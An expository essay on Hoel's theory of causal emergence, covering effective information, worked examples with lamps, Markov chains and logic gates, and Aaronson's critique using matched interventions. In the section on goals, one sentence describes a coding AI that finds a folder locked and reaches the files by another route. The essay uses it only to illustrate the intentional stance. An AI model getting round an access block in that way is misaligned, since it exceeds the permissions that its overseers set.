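# Causal emergence, effective information and the choice of a level of description

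## What is a level of description, and what would make one privileged?

Causal emergence is the claim that a coarse model of a system can carry more causal information than the fine-grained model it summarises. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues gave the claim a mathematical form in 2013, and researchers have since applied the mathematics to cellular automata, brain scans and gene networks. The claim sounds wrong at first because a coarse model only removes detail, and it is hard to see how that could add information.

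A computer is the usual example of a system with several levels. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) lists its hardware circuitry, machine code and operating system. If a file disappears from the screen, an engineer with a probe could trace the disappearance to voltages in particular transistors, a programmer could trace it to an instruction that overwrote a few bytes, and the owner would say that the operating system emptied the trash. All three are right, which leaves the question of whether the voltages, the instruction or the operating system caused the file to disappear.

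In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) reject two quick answers. The first is relativism, which holds that no level has a special claim to be the one where causation happens. They object that some levels clearly capture a computer's workings better than others, because grouping its components at random produces variables that average over parts of unrelated transistors. The second is reductionism, which holds that only the bottom level does anything. They object that this would make most of what biologists and economists study causally idle. This objection is weaker, since a reductionist can reply that causally idle categories are still useful.

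Levels belong to descriptions, not to the things described. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, the philosopher Christian List (2022) points out that a computer has both physical and computational properties, so there is no answer to which level the computer itself belongs to. On one of the definitions List sets out, a level is a way of sorting all the possible states of the world into classes, where people working at that level can tell the classes apart but not the members of a class. Levels in this sense may both be above a third without either being above the other, as biology and geology may be with physics. List also separates levels as a feature of how people think from levels as a feature of reality. A *privileged level*, strictly speaking, is a feature of reality, because facts about the system pick it out regardless of an observer's interests.

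### A lamp with four states

The measures behind causal emergence apply to small, completely specified models. Take an invented party lamp. While lit, it shows red, green or blue, and every second it jumps to one of those colours at random, possibly the same one again. Once dark, it stays dark. Those four possibilities are its *states*, and a *transition matrix* gives, for each present state, the probability of each next state:

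| Now | Next: red | Next: green | Next: blue | Next: dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Green | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers come from *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016), but the lamp example does not. This table is the lamp's *microscale*, meaning the most detailed description in this model. A real lamp could be described in more detail, by its circuits and atoms.

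*Coarse-graining* means grouping several detailed states into one and describing the system by the groups. The resulting description is called a *macroscale*. Grouping the three colours as "lit" shrinks the matrix to two rows, in which lit always leads to lit and dark always leads to dark. No randomness remains, because the only randomness was in which colour came next.

Other groupings do worse. One puts red with dark, and green with blue. If the lamp starts equally often in each state of a group, it then stays in that group two times out of three, and this weak tendency is all the grouping preserves of how the lamp works. Four states allow 15 groupings, counting the full description and the one that lumps everything together. Eight states allow 4,140, and Jansma and Hoel say that a scale chosen at random from such a set is often "junk".

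Some versions of the theory also forbid certain groupings. In the 2013 paper that forms the first chapter of Hoel's dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi study networks of elements that are each on or off, and they require a grouping to erase the identity of the elements it merges. For two elements, they would allow "both on" against "anything else", but not "first one on" against "first one off", since anyone using the second grouping must still know which element is which. Such a rule is the modeller's choice, and it affects which level can score highest.

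### Setting a state and watching one

Two bulbs controlled by the same hidden switch turn on and off together, so an observer can predict the second perfectly from the first. But unscrewing the first while both are lit leaves the second on, which shows that the first does not cause the second to light. Unscrewing the bulb is an *intervention*, in which an experimenter sets a variable to a value *x* and overrides whatever would normally have determined it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as *do(x)*. Hoel's measures use interventions because observation alone cannot distinguish causation from correlation.

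An observer can also miss part of how a system behaves. The party lamp never goes dark once lit, so someone who watches it from then on will see only "lit", however long they watch, and learn nothing about what dark leads to. An experimenter can find out in a few seconds by setting the lamp to each of its states.

That experimenter has to decide how often to set each state, and the list of those probabilities is the *intervention distribution*. At the microscale, Hoel gives each of the lamp's four states a quarter of the trials. At the macroscale, he gives each coarse state an equal share, so "dark" gets half the trials and "lit" gets the other half, which he splits evenly among the colours. Red therefore drops from a quarter of the trials to a sixth, and dark rises from a quarter to a half. Some of the sharpest criticism of causal emergence starts from this difference in how often the two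 experiments set the same detailed states.

### Counting in bits

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a variable whose values have probabilities *p*, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. A switch that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely states have 2 bits. A switch that its owner leaves on for 99 days in every 100 has only 0.08 bits, since there is hardly anything to be unsure about.

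*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one variable tells about another, on average:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where the last term is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Flip a faultless switch on and off equally often, and it shares 1 bit with its bulb. If the bulb obeys only nine times in ten, the figure drops to 0.53 bits. Now take the faultless switch again, leave it on for 99 days in 100, and just watch. It shares 0.08 bits with its bulb, although the wiring is as good as ever.

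This is the practical reason for fixing the intervention distribution in advance. *Effective information*, or EI, is the mutual information between a system's present and next state when an experimenter sets every present state equally often, so the owner's habits don't affect it. Hoel compares the faultless switch, which has an EI of 1 bit, with a dial whose 256 settings control 256 levels of brightness, which has an EI of 8 bits. Both work perfectly, but the dial has a higher EI because it has more settings.

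### What the detailed facts settle

Anyone who knows the lamp's four-state table, the grouping and the rule for averaging over a group can work out the two-state table. Philosophers call this kind of dependence *supervenience*, and *Supervenience* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Its example is a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy may differ from the original in price and authorship, but it must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes. Likewise, the lamp cannot go from lit to dark unless its detailed state changes, although its detailed state can change from red to green while the lamp stays lit.

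Red, green and blue are three ways of being lit. This is an example of *multiple realisation*, in which many detailed states correspond to one coarse state. The philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the idea into debates about the mind in 1967. According to *Multiple Realizability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam observed that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem able to feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, and concluded that pain cannot be identical with any one kind of brain state. Temperature is similar, since it is the average kinetic energy of molecules in a gas but something else in a plasma.

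Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi accept supervenience without reservation and add no ingredients at the macroscale, so causal emergence is no claim about new forces that switch on in large systems. Supervenience is what makes the claimed gain puzzling. Multiple realisation is where Hoel says it comes from: a cause may leave open which detailed state follows and still settle which group that state falls in. (An old philosophical argument holds that if the details already do all the causal work, the coarse states have none left to do.)

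### Three meanings of "privileged"

In the plainest sense, a "privileged" level might be the one most useful to an observer. David Wolpert and colleagues formalised this idea as state space compression in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014). An analyst names a quantity of interest, then looks for a coarse model that predicts it well with little computation and measurement. *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016), which uses the method, notes that if accuracy were the only standard, the best compression would be no compression. A coarse model can be best only because the method also counts the computation and measurement each model requires. The best model therefore depends on the question and the resources available. For example, someone estimating the lamp's electricity bill needs to know only whether it is lit or dark,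 while a photographer needs to know its colours.

"Privileged" might instead mean *most predictive per bit of description*. Collisions between individual gas molecules call for probabilities, but according to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, concise and exact equations connect a gas's pressure and temperature. A few numbers can therefore predict much of what the gas will do, without a list of every molecule's state. This standard doesn't refer to a particular user, so it is closer to a fact about the system. But it doesn't distinguish causation from correlation. One bit about the first of the two bulbs predicts one full bit about the second, even though the first causes nothing in the second. In a contrasting example from Hoel, the exact positions and motions of every particle in a room would in theory predict that the thermostat reads 20°C, but the reading depended only on the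 temperature, and a vast number of other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

Both standards are also limited in what they can establish. A reductionist can accept that coarse models are compact and need less computation, but hold that they have no other advantage. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls this position the "null hypothesis" of reductionism. Compression can preserve or lose information but never add any, so on this view a coarse model can at best match the full one.

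Causal emergence goes past that ceiling, because it takes "privileged" to mean *strongest in causation*. The privileged level is the one whose states, when an experimenter sets them, make the most difference to what happens next. Hoel calculates an EI of 0.81 bits for the four-state matrix and 1 bit for the two-state version. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi call the scale at which EI peaks an "intrinsic property" of the system, and say that it "carves nature at its joints". In their view, researchers can still study the brain at the level of ion channels, but the scale at which EI peaks doesn't depend on the observer.

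The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was unconvinced, remarking in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) that even the most orthodox reductionist already agrees that one moves to higher levels to make predictions and tell useful causal stories. Hoel replied that higher scales "provably" have more causal influence, and that reductionists do not grant this. But the proof is about EI, which includes the equal-shares rule. If that rule is just one reasonable choice among several, the result again depends on an observer's preferences, and "strongest in causation" starts to look like a special case of "most useful".

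### Why goals depend on the answer

Attributing a goal to something requires first choosing a level at which to describe it. Suppose an AI system that writes software finds a folder locked and reaches the files by another route. One true description of the episode consists of multiplications and additions over a very long list of numbers. Another names the parts of a neural network and the signals that pass between them. A third, the only one of the three that mentions a goal, treats the system as an agent that wanted to finish its task. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing things the intentional stance.

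William James drew the same contrast in 1890, in a passage that Hoel borrowed for an essay on agency. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet and stop at any obstacle, whereas Romeo climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. An example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what an agent description adds. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian is trying to do will predict that the next digit is 1. Nobody could predict this from a record of nerve signals and muscle contractions, because people can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and press a button in many physically different ways.

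That example shows that a higher-level description can be useful and predictive. Hoel goes further, and told Quanta Magazine that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". If he is right, whether an AI system has goals could depend on a calculation about the system. If higher levels are merely convenient for prediction, the answer depends on what the person asking needs to predict, and two people with different needs could give different answers without either being wrong. Even on Hoel's view, the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the level with the highest score will be the one that describes the system as wanting things.

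### From consciousness research to a theory of scales

EI began as a tool for studying consciousness. Tononi and Olaf Sporns used it in a 2003 paper on measuring the integration of information in networks. Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) describes the method, which replaces the outputs of one part of a network with random noise and measures how much information the responses of another part share with that noise. In 2013, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi applied the measure to whole systems, compared its value at different scales, and found cases where a macroscale scored higher. Hoel's 2017 paper on maps and territories, in the journal *Entropy*, recast the result in terms of Claude Shannon's theory of communication channels. He revised the theory in 2025, and the journal *Patterns* published the revision in January 2026. In it, Hoel names two faults in the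 original: it depended on EI, whose equal weighting of states is contested, and it selected a single scale and ignored the others. The new version scores each scale by how reliably its states lead to particular next states and how little those next states overlap. It does not raise the score of systems with more states, as EI does, and it allows several scales of one system to contribute.

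## How can a coarse model score higher than the full one?

Grouping the party lamp's three colours raises its EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, although the lamp stays the same. EI depends on how many states a model has and how reliably they lead to distinct results. A coarse model can therefore score higher if it gains more from reliability than it loses by having fewer states.

### The difference a state makes

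Suppose an experimenter sets the lamp to each of its four states equally often and records the state that follows. Over all the trials, each state follows a quarter of the time, and these frequencies are called the *pooled effects*. After red, each colour follows a third of the time and dark never does, which is slightly different from the pooled effects. Dark is always followed by dark, which is a much larger difference. Setting the lamp to dark therefore makes more difference to the next state than setting it to red.

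Hoel measures that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. If state *i* leads to state *j* with probability pᵢⱼ, and *j* has a share qⱼ of the pooled effects, the divergence is

Dᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ),

where impossible transitions contribute nothing. Red has three possible effects, each with a probability of 1/3 against a pooled share of 1/4, so its divergence is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Green and blue have the same value. Dark has one possible effect, with a probability of 1 against a pooled share of 1/4, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. EI is the average over all *n* states:

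EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ.

For the lamp, that is (0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) / 4, or 0.81 bits.

This average equals the mutual information between the present and next state under equal shares. Expanding the logarithm gives the entropy of the pooled effects minus the average entropy of each state's effects. Knowing the lamp's present state reduces uncertainty about the next one from 2 bits to an average of 1.19 bits, a difference of 0.81 bits.

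Hoel illustrates the range of the measure with three four-state *Markov chains*, which are systems whose next state depends only on the present one. In the first chain, each state leads with certainty to one state, and no two lead to the same one, so every divergence is 2 bits and the EI is also 2 bits. In the second, every state leads to all four with equal probability, so setting a state makes no difference and the EI is 0. In the third, two states lead to each of the first three states with probability 1/3, and the other two always lead to the fourth. The pooled shares are therefore 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. Each state's possible effects are twice as likely as their pooled shares, so the EI is 1 bit.

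### Noise and overlap

A system can fall short of the maximum EI in two ways. A state may lead to several different results, which is noise, or different states may lead to the same result. *Determinism* measures how far a system is free of noise, and *degeneracy* measures how much the results overlap:

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of each state's effects) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the pooled effects) / log₂ n

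Subtracting one from the other leaves EI divided by log₂ n, so

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Hoel's early papers call the part in brackets *effectiveness*. It runs from 0 to 1, while log₂ n grows with the number of states. The table shows this split for the three chains, the party lamp, and an invented second lamp that always turns red if it was lit and stays dark if it was dark. The numbers for the second lamp come from Hoel, who presents them as a case with no noise and doesn't mention a lamp.

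| System | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state leads to a different state | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two states scatter, two lead to the fourth | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Every state leads anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Party lamp | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Lamp that returns to red | 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The two lamps have the same EI for opposite reasons. Nobody can predict the party lamp's next colour. The other lamp is perfectly predictable, but someone who sees it turn red cannot tell which colour came before. Grouping the colours as "lit" raises the EI of both lamps to 1 bit.

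### Seven states that scatter

Hoel makes the same point with a larger chain of eight states. From any of the first seven states, the system moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7. The eighth state always leads to itself.

The microscale calculation starts with the pooled effects. Each of the first seven states receives 1/7 from seven of the eight rows, so its pooled share is (7 × 1/7) / 8, or 1/8. The eighth state receives 1 from its own row and nothing from the others, so its share is also 1/8. The divergences are then

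- for each of the seven scattering states, log₂((1/7) / (1/8)) = log₂(8/7) = 0.193 bits;
- for the eighth state, log₂(1 / (1/8)) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The average is (7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8, which comes to 0.54 bits. (Hoel's paper prints 0.55.)

Grouping the seven scattering states into one coarse state leaves two states. To set the coarse state, the experimenter sets each of the seven equally often and averages the results, a definition that has drawn its own objections. The coarse state and the eighth state each always lead to themselves. Each has a pooled share of 1/2 and a divergence of log₂ 2, so the EI is 1 bit.

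Going from eight states to two cuts the highest possible EI from 3 bits to 1. But effectiveness rises from 0.18 to 1, because the microscale was so noisy that it reached less than a fifth of its maximum. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi split the change into a gain from effectiveness and a loss from size:

gain = (coarse effectiveness − detailed effectiveness) × log₂(coarse states)

loss = detailed effectiveness × (log₂(detailed states) − log₂(coarse states))

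For the eight-state chain, the gain is 0.82 × 1 = 0.82 bits and the loss is 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 bits, which leaves a net gain of 0.46 bits. The loss is small because the extra states contributed so little. It follows from the formulas that a coarse model can never beat a microscale whose effectiveness is 1, and that a coarse model with *m* states can never score above log₂ m. Every coarse model is at a disadvantage because it has fewer states, and *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which revises the theory, argues that EI underestimates causal emergence.

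The coarse model can score higher even when the seven states are not interchangeable. Hoel also gives a version in which each state scatters in its own way. For instance, one reaches only five of the seven, and another returns to itself three times in seven. The microscale now has an EI of 0.81 bits, and the two-state model still has 1 bit. About 0.26 of the 0.81 bits concern which of the seven states the experimenter set. The coarse model leaves out that information and still scores higher, so a gain in EI doesn't mean that the omitted details made no difference.

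The gap widens as the scattering group grows. The two-state model always has 1 bit of effective information, while the microscale has 0.08 bits with 100 states, of which 99 scatter among themselves, and about 0.01 bits with 1,000 states.

### Gates that misfire

The 2013 paper shows how grouping can reduce noise in a small network. An AND gate should turn on at the next step only if both its inputs are on. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi connect four of these gates, A, B, C and D, so that A and B both feed C and D, while C and D both feed A and B. Each gate always turns on when it should, but when it should stay off, it still turns on 30 per cent of the time. (*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* swaps the chances of staying off and misfiring, but only the order given here reproduces the published scores.) The microscale has an EI of 1.15 bits out of a possible 4.

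The best grouping treats A and B as one element, which is "on" when both gates are on and "off" otherwise, and does the same for C and D. This raises the EI to 1.55 bits out of a possible 2. A coarse element turns on by mistake only if both of its gates misfire in the same step, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of cases. Engineers make reliable machines from unreliable parts in the same way, by requiring several parts to agree. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi attribute 91 per cent of the gain in effectiveness to lower noise and the rest to lower degeneracy.

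A coarse model's score depends heavily on how the states are grouped. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports only 0.18 bits for another coarse model of the same network. That model tracks one gate in each pair and ignores its partner, so nothing checks for a misfire.

### Gates that never misfire

A coarse model can also score higher than the full one in a system without noise. The 2013 paper's example has six AND gates, arranged as three pairs in a ring. Both gates in each pair take their inputs from the two gates of the previous pair. Six on/off gates have 64 possible states, so the highest possible EI is 6 bits, but this system's EI is 2.43 bits.

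The shortfall comes entirely from degeneracy. A pair of gates has four settings: both on, both off, or either one on alone. The next pair turns on only if both gates are on, so the other three settings all leave it off. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (Balduzzi, 2011) measures effective information one outcome at a time, by how many of the possible inputs each outcome rules out. On this measure, an AND gate that turns on generates log₂(4/1), or 2 bits, since only one of the four inputs could have caused it. A gate that stays off generates log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. An experimenter who sets all four inputs equally often sees "off" three times as often as "on", so the average is 0.81 bits per pair, or 2.43 bits for three pairs.

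Balduzzi used his measure to judge coarse descriptions too. He applied it to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and to Hopfield networks, which are simple models of memory. He called a process emergent if a coarser description expressed it better. He also compared the information a whole system generates with the sum of the information its parts generate. This comparison distinguished blank patches of the grid from gliders, which are small patterns that travel across it.

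In the best coarse model of the ring of gates, each pair is "on" if both gates are on and "off" otherwise. Each coarse element then copies the one before it. The eight coarse states lead to eight different results, so the EI is 3 bits, the maximum for eight states. Having fewer states lowers the EI by about 1.2 bits, but removing degeneracy raises it by about 1.8.

The coarse model scores higher because the experimenter now turns on both gates of a pair in half the trials instead of a quarter. The gates were already perfect, so the coarse model can't be correcting errors in them. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson objects to this change in frequency and holds that each coarse state's share of the trials should be the sum of the shares of the detailed states it contains.

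### Grouping moments as well as parts

A coarse model can also merge time steps. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi describe two elements that respond only to bursts, producing two spikes in a row when they receive two in a row. Measured one step ahead, the EI is only 0.16 bits, because one can't tell from a single spike whether a burst is under way. Measuring two steps ahead without grouping gives 1.38 bits. Treating every two steps as one, and counting two spikes as "on" and anything else as "off", gives 2 bits, with no noise and no degeneracy. The fairer comparison is between 1.38 and 2, since the one-step experiment captures only half of the burst mechanism.

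Their largest example groups both elements and time steps. Nine elements form three clusters, loosely modelled on minicolumns, narrow columns of neurons in the cortex. The elements fire spontaneously at slightly different rates. If a whole cluster has been silent for two steps, it normally stays silent for the next two, but a synchronised burst from another cluster makes its elements more likely to fire. The coarse model gives each cluster three states ("inhibited", "receptive" and "bursting") and merges every two steps into one. Its EI is 3.51 bits, compared with 0.59 for the microscale, because the drop in noise far outweighs a slight rise in degeneracy.

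Nobody has shown that this is the best coarse model of the nine elements. Over two steps, the system has 262,144 (2¹⁸) detailed states, too many for an exhaustive search, so the researchers assumed from smaller examples that their grouping was the best. Checking every grouping takes 1 EI calculation for a single on-off element, 5 for two elements, 27 for three and 180 for four, so even modest networks require shortcuts.

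The microscale sometimes has the higher EI. In the paper's supplement, nine logic gates together compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The circuit has an EI of 2 bits when described as one component with two inputs and an output, and 7.43 bits when described gate by gate. The gates have no noise and little degeneracy, so grouping them brings a large loss and almost no gain. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi add that real circuits often consist of many noisy analogue parts, with enough duplication to cancel the noise. If the model began with those parts, a coarser level might have the higher EI. Whether a coarser description of a computer chip scores higher therefore depends on which description counts as the microscale.

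### A coarse description as a code

Four years later, Hoel explained these results with an idea that Claude Shannon had published in 1948. A *communication channel* is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, such as a crackling telephone line. The amount of information that gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's *capacity* is the most that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

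C = max over p(X) of I(X;Y).

The party lamp can serve as a channel if one person sets its state and another looks at it a second later. If red, green, blue and dark stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, the sender puts in 2 bits per step, but a receiver who sees green cannot tell whether the sender chose red, green or blue. On average, 1.19 bits are lost and 0.81 get through. If any colour stands for 0 and dark for 1, the sender puts in only 1 bit per step, but all of it gets through. In Hoel's example, a message of twelve binary digits takes six steps with the first code and very probably arrives with errors, while with the second it takes twelve steps and arrives intact.

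On this view, a macroscale is a code that groups together inputs a receiver could not have told apart, so that only reliable messages remain. Hoel defines a system's *causal capacity* as the highest EI that any permitted model of it can reach. This can never exceed Shannon's capacity, because setting a coarse state means setting detailed states in certain proportions, and grouping the results afterwards can only lose information.

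The comparison explains how the score can rise although grouping adds nothing to the system. The capacity is already present at the microscale, although Hoel writes that emergence "really is like getting something for nothing", as people once said of Shannon's discovery. The lamp's four-state matrix has a capacity of 1 bit whether or not anyone groups the colours. It scores only 0.81 bits because each state gets a quarter of the trials. A sender could reach 1 bit without any coarse states by choosing dark half the time and a colour the other half.

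### Why symmetric systems show no gain

A standard result about channels is that, at the best input distribution, every input in use has the same divergence from the pooled effects. If one state has a higher divergence than another, moving some trials to it raises the average. In the party lamp, dark has a divergence of 2 bits and each colour has 0.415, so dark should get more trials. Grouping the colours gives it more, which changes the pooled effects to 1/6 for each colour and 1/2 for dark. All four divergences are then 1 bit, so no further change in the shares of trials can raise the average.

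In a *symmetric* system, every row of the transition matrix contains the same probabilities in a different order, and so does every column. All the divergences are therefore equal before any states are grouped. Hoel concludes that causal emergence is impossible unless this symmetry is broken. For example, a system with four states in a ring might move to the next state nine times in ten and otherwise stay put. Noise lowers its EI to 1.53 bits out of a possible 2, but no grouping can raise it because the noise affects every state equally.

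Asymmetry doesn't guarantee a gain either. The chain in which two states scatter and two lead to the fourth is asymmetric, but each state has a divergence of exactly 1 bit. Giving the states equal shares therefore already reaches the chain's capacity, so no coarse model can score higher.

If the most fundamental laws of physics take each state of the world to exactly one other state, and never take two states to the same one, then effectiveness at the lowest level is 1 and causal emergence cannot occur there. Hoel regards it as an open question whether physics is like this. He adds that only completely isolated systems would behave this way, since open systems are exposed to outside noise. He also says his method would still help scientists choose a scale when they can't observe or model the lowest one. This last reply is a retreat, because it defends causal emergence as a guide for researchers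 with incomplete knowledge, which a reductionist can accept.

### Leaving states out

A modeller can also raise EI by dropping states from the model. Hoel gives another eight-state chain, in which six states lead to any of the eight with equal probability and each of the other two leads only to itself. The full model has an EI of 0.63 bits. A model that includes only the two stable states has 1 bit, because it leaves out the three-quarters of trials that start in a state with a random successor. Hoel counts this as a macroscale too, since it has fewer states.

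This example is weaker than the others because the smaller model covers only a quarter of the system's states. A coarse model that groups the six random states into one and keeps the two stable ones separate covers every state and scores higher, with an EI of 1.21 bits. Hoel's paper does not include this calculation.

Modellers can leave out whole elements as well as states. They may freeze an element in one position as a background condition, or let it vary without recording it, which engineers call *black-boxing*. Hoel combines these choices with coarse-graining in a network of eight elements. He estimates the network's capacity by searching through millions of input distributions by computer. As he allows more kinds of model, the highest EI rises towards that capacity, because each new kind gives another way to change how often the experimenter sets each detailed state.

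The 2017 paper leaves open which kinds of model are allowable, but states as a general principle that more freedom brings causal capacity closer to channel capacity. The 2013 paper was stricter. It rules out groupings that preserve the identity of merged elements, so a model can't merge two gates and then track only one of them. The 2017 paper lets the modeller leave the other gate out. The highest EI, and the model that reaches it, can therefore change with the list of permitted models, even when the transition matrix and the equal-shares rule stay the same.

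## Does the gain survive matched interventions?

After reading Hoel's 2017 paper in full, Aaronson objected that the gain in EI is "just a normalization trick". A few days earlier, Quanta Magazine had printed his milder remark that causal emergence held little for a reductionist to dispute.

The example is the eight-state chain in which seven states move at random among themselves and the eighth always leads to itself. (Aaronson sends all seven to state 1, which gives the same scores.) Setting all eight states equally often starts the chain in the group of seven in 7/8 of the trials, while setting the two groups equally often starts it there in half. The microscale's 0.54 bits and the macroscale's 1 bit therefore come from experiments with different inputs. Aaronson wants the group shares to follow from the detailed shares, which here means 7/8 and 1/8. He argues that anyone who knows the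 detailed state also knows the group, and so can predict at least as well as someone who knows only the group.

### Why grouping cannot add information

A standard theorem called the *data processing inequality* backs him up. Let X be the system's detailed state now, Y its detailed state one step later, and f the rule that assigns each state to its group. Then

I(f(X); f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y).

In words, if both models describe the same trials, the present group never tells more about the next group than the present detailed state tells about the next detailed state. To see why, split the detailed information into two parts:

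I(X; Y) = I(f(X); Y) + I(X; Y | f(X)).

The last term is the information that the present detailed state adds about the next one when the present group is already known. It is never negative. For the party lamp it is zero, because if we already know that the lamp is lit, knowing that it is red doesn't help us predict its next colour. Grouping the next states as well can only lose more information.

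The inequality holds no matter how often the experimenter sets each state. Aaronson therefore only has to insist on the same trials at both levels, and doesn't have to show that any particular way of dividing them among the states is right.

### Four systems with matched inputs

Aaronson describes the correction in words, but the arithmetic for the eight-state chain is short:

- With equal shares for the eight detailed states, the microscale scores 0.54 bits, as before.
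- If the experimenter records the same trials by group, the shares are 7/8 and 1/8. Each group always leads to itself, so the score is the entropy of those shares, (7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) log₂ 8, which is again 0.54 bits.
- Now give each group half the trials but record every detailed state. Each scattering state gets 1/14 of the trials and the eighth state gets 1/2, and the pooled effects have the same shares. A scattering state's divergence is log₂((1/7) / (1/14)), or 1 bit. The eighth state's is log₂(1 / (1/2)), also 1 bit. The microscale now scores 1 bit.

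The table makes the same comparison, in bits, for three other systems from Hoel's papers: the chain whose seven states each have different transition probabilities, the four noisy AND gates, and the six deterministic ones. The leftmost and rightmost columns match Hoel's published figures, apart from a small rounding difference. The middle two columns are new calculations.

| System | Equal detailed shares, detailed model | Equal detailed shares, coarse model | Equal group shares, detailed model | Equal group shares, coarse model |
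|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states scatter alike | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven states scatter differently | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Four misfiring gates | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Six perfect gates | 2.43 | 2.43 | 3 | 3 |

Causal emergence compares the leftmost score in each row with the rightmost. With matched inputs, the coarse model scores the same as the fine-grained model in three systems and lower in the remaining one, where grouping discards useful information.

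With the misfiring gates, the detailed model scores the same 1.55 bits as the coarse model when given the coarse model's inputs. This is the most surprising case, because the gain looked like error correction. The detailed model already has the redundancy that makes the correction possible. Two gates that should be on always both turn on, so if one is on and its partner is off, a gate has misfired.

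The original gain therefore combines two effects:

gain in EI = benefit of the new inputs − information lost by grouping.

For the chain whose states scatter differently, giving each group an equal share of the inputs raises the detailed score by 0.34 bits, from 0.81 to 1.15. Grouping the states then loses 0.15 bits, which leaves the published gain of 0.19. By the data processing inequality, grouping can't add information, so any gain must come from the change in inputs.

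The gain still shows that some of a system's states largely duplicate each other, so an experimenter who gives every state equal time wastes trials. It also identifies a grouping that would waste fewer. This information about the transition matrix is often useful, but it isn't evidence that the coarse model contains causal information missing from the detailed one.

### Weighting a light switch by its atoms

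Hoel replied within days in a five-page document, and also argued his case in the comments on Aaronson's post. Aaronson linked to the document from the post but stood by what he had written. Hoel denied any conflict with the data processing inequality and again compared macroscales to codes. Strictly speaking, he is right that causal emergence violates no theorem, because the inequality doesn't cover comparisons between experiments with different inputs. But the comparison to codes doesn't support his case any further, because any information a code transmits also passes through the detailed channel.

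In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) makes a better argument, using the ordinary causal claim that a light switch influences a bulb. The obvious way to measure that influence is to put the switch up in half the trials and down in the other half. If matching required an equal share of trials for every arrangement of the switch's atoms, the experimenter would first have to know how many arrangements count as "up" and how many as "down".

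Suppose "up" has 99 times as many arrangements as "down". If each arrangement were equally likely, the switch would be up in 99 of 100 trials, and a faultless switch would score 0.08 bits. A different spring might change the ratio, and therefore the score, even if the switch still controlled the bulb just as well. Hoel made a similar point about neurons. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug weakens one neuron's influence on another needs to compare "firing" with "not firing", and doesn't need to count the subatomic states behind each. Researchers running a clinical trial likewise don't set the size of the treatment group by counting molecular arrangements.

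This is a good reason not to weight coarse interventions by the number of ways to realise them, but not a good reason to compare the resulting score with one from a different experiment. The experimenter can match the inputs without counting atoms by flipping the switch up in half the trials and using the same trials for the detailed model. The switch then scores 1 bit at the coarse level, and the detailed model scores at least as much.

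Hoel rejects this kind of matching as well. In his view, an experimenter who divides trials by group is already treating the microscale as a macroscale. His example has four elements, A, B, C and D, and a coarse model that leaves out D. Matching, he says, would mean leaving D out of the detailed model too, which would then no longer be the microscale. But an experimenter can hold D fixed in every trial and still record it, so the detailed model keeps all its states even though the experimenter doesn't set some of them.

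The two men disagree about whether a level of description includes a rule for how often to set each of its states. Hoel assumes it does, in which case each level has its own experiment and a coarse level can score higher. Otherwise, the choice of frequencies is a separate decision that can favour either level. Jacques Distler took the second view in a comment on Aaronson's post, arguing that picking one distribution over the groups adds information that the microphysics does not determine.

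In his essay, Hoel also says that a much stronger criticism than Aaronson's is that nobody has proved EI is the uniquely correct measure of causation, and that a better measure might show no gain.

### A dozen measures of causation

Comolatti and Hoel took up that worry in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (2022), a revised version of which appeared in *Entropy* as *Consilience in Causation* (2025). They collected measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and biology, and tested whether each could be higher at a macroscale.

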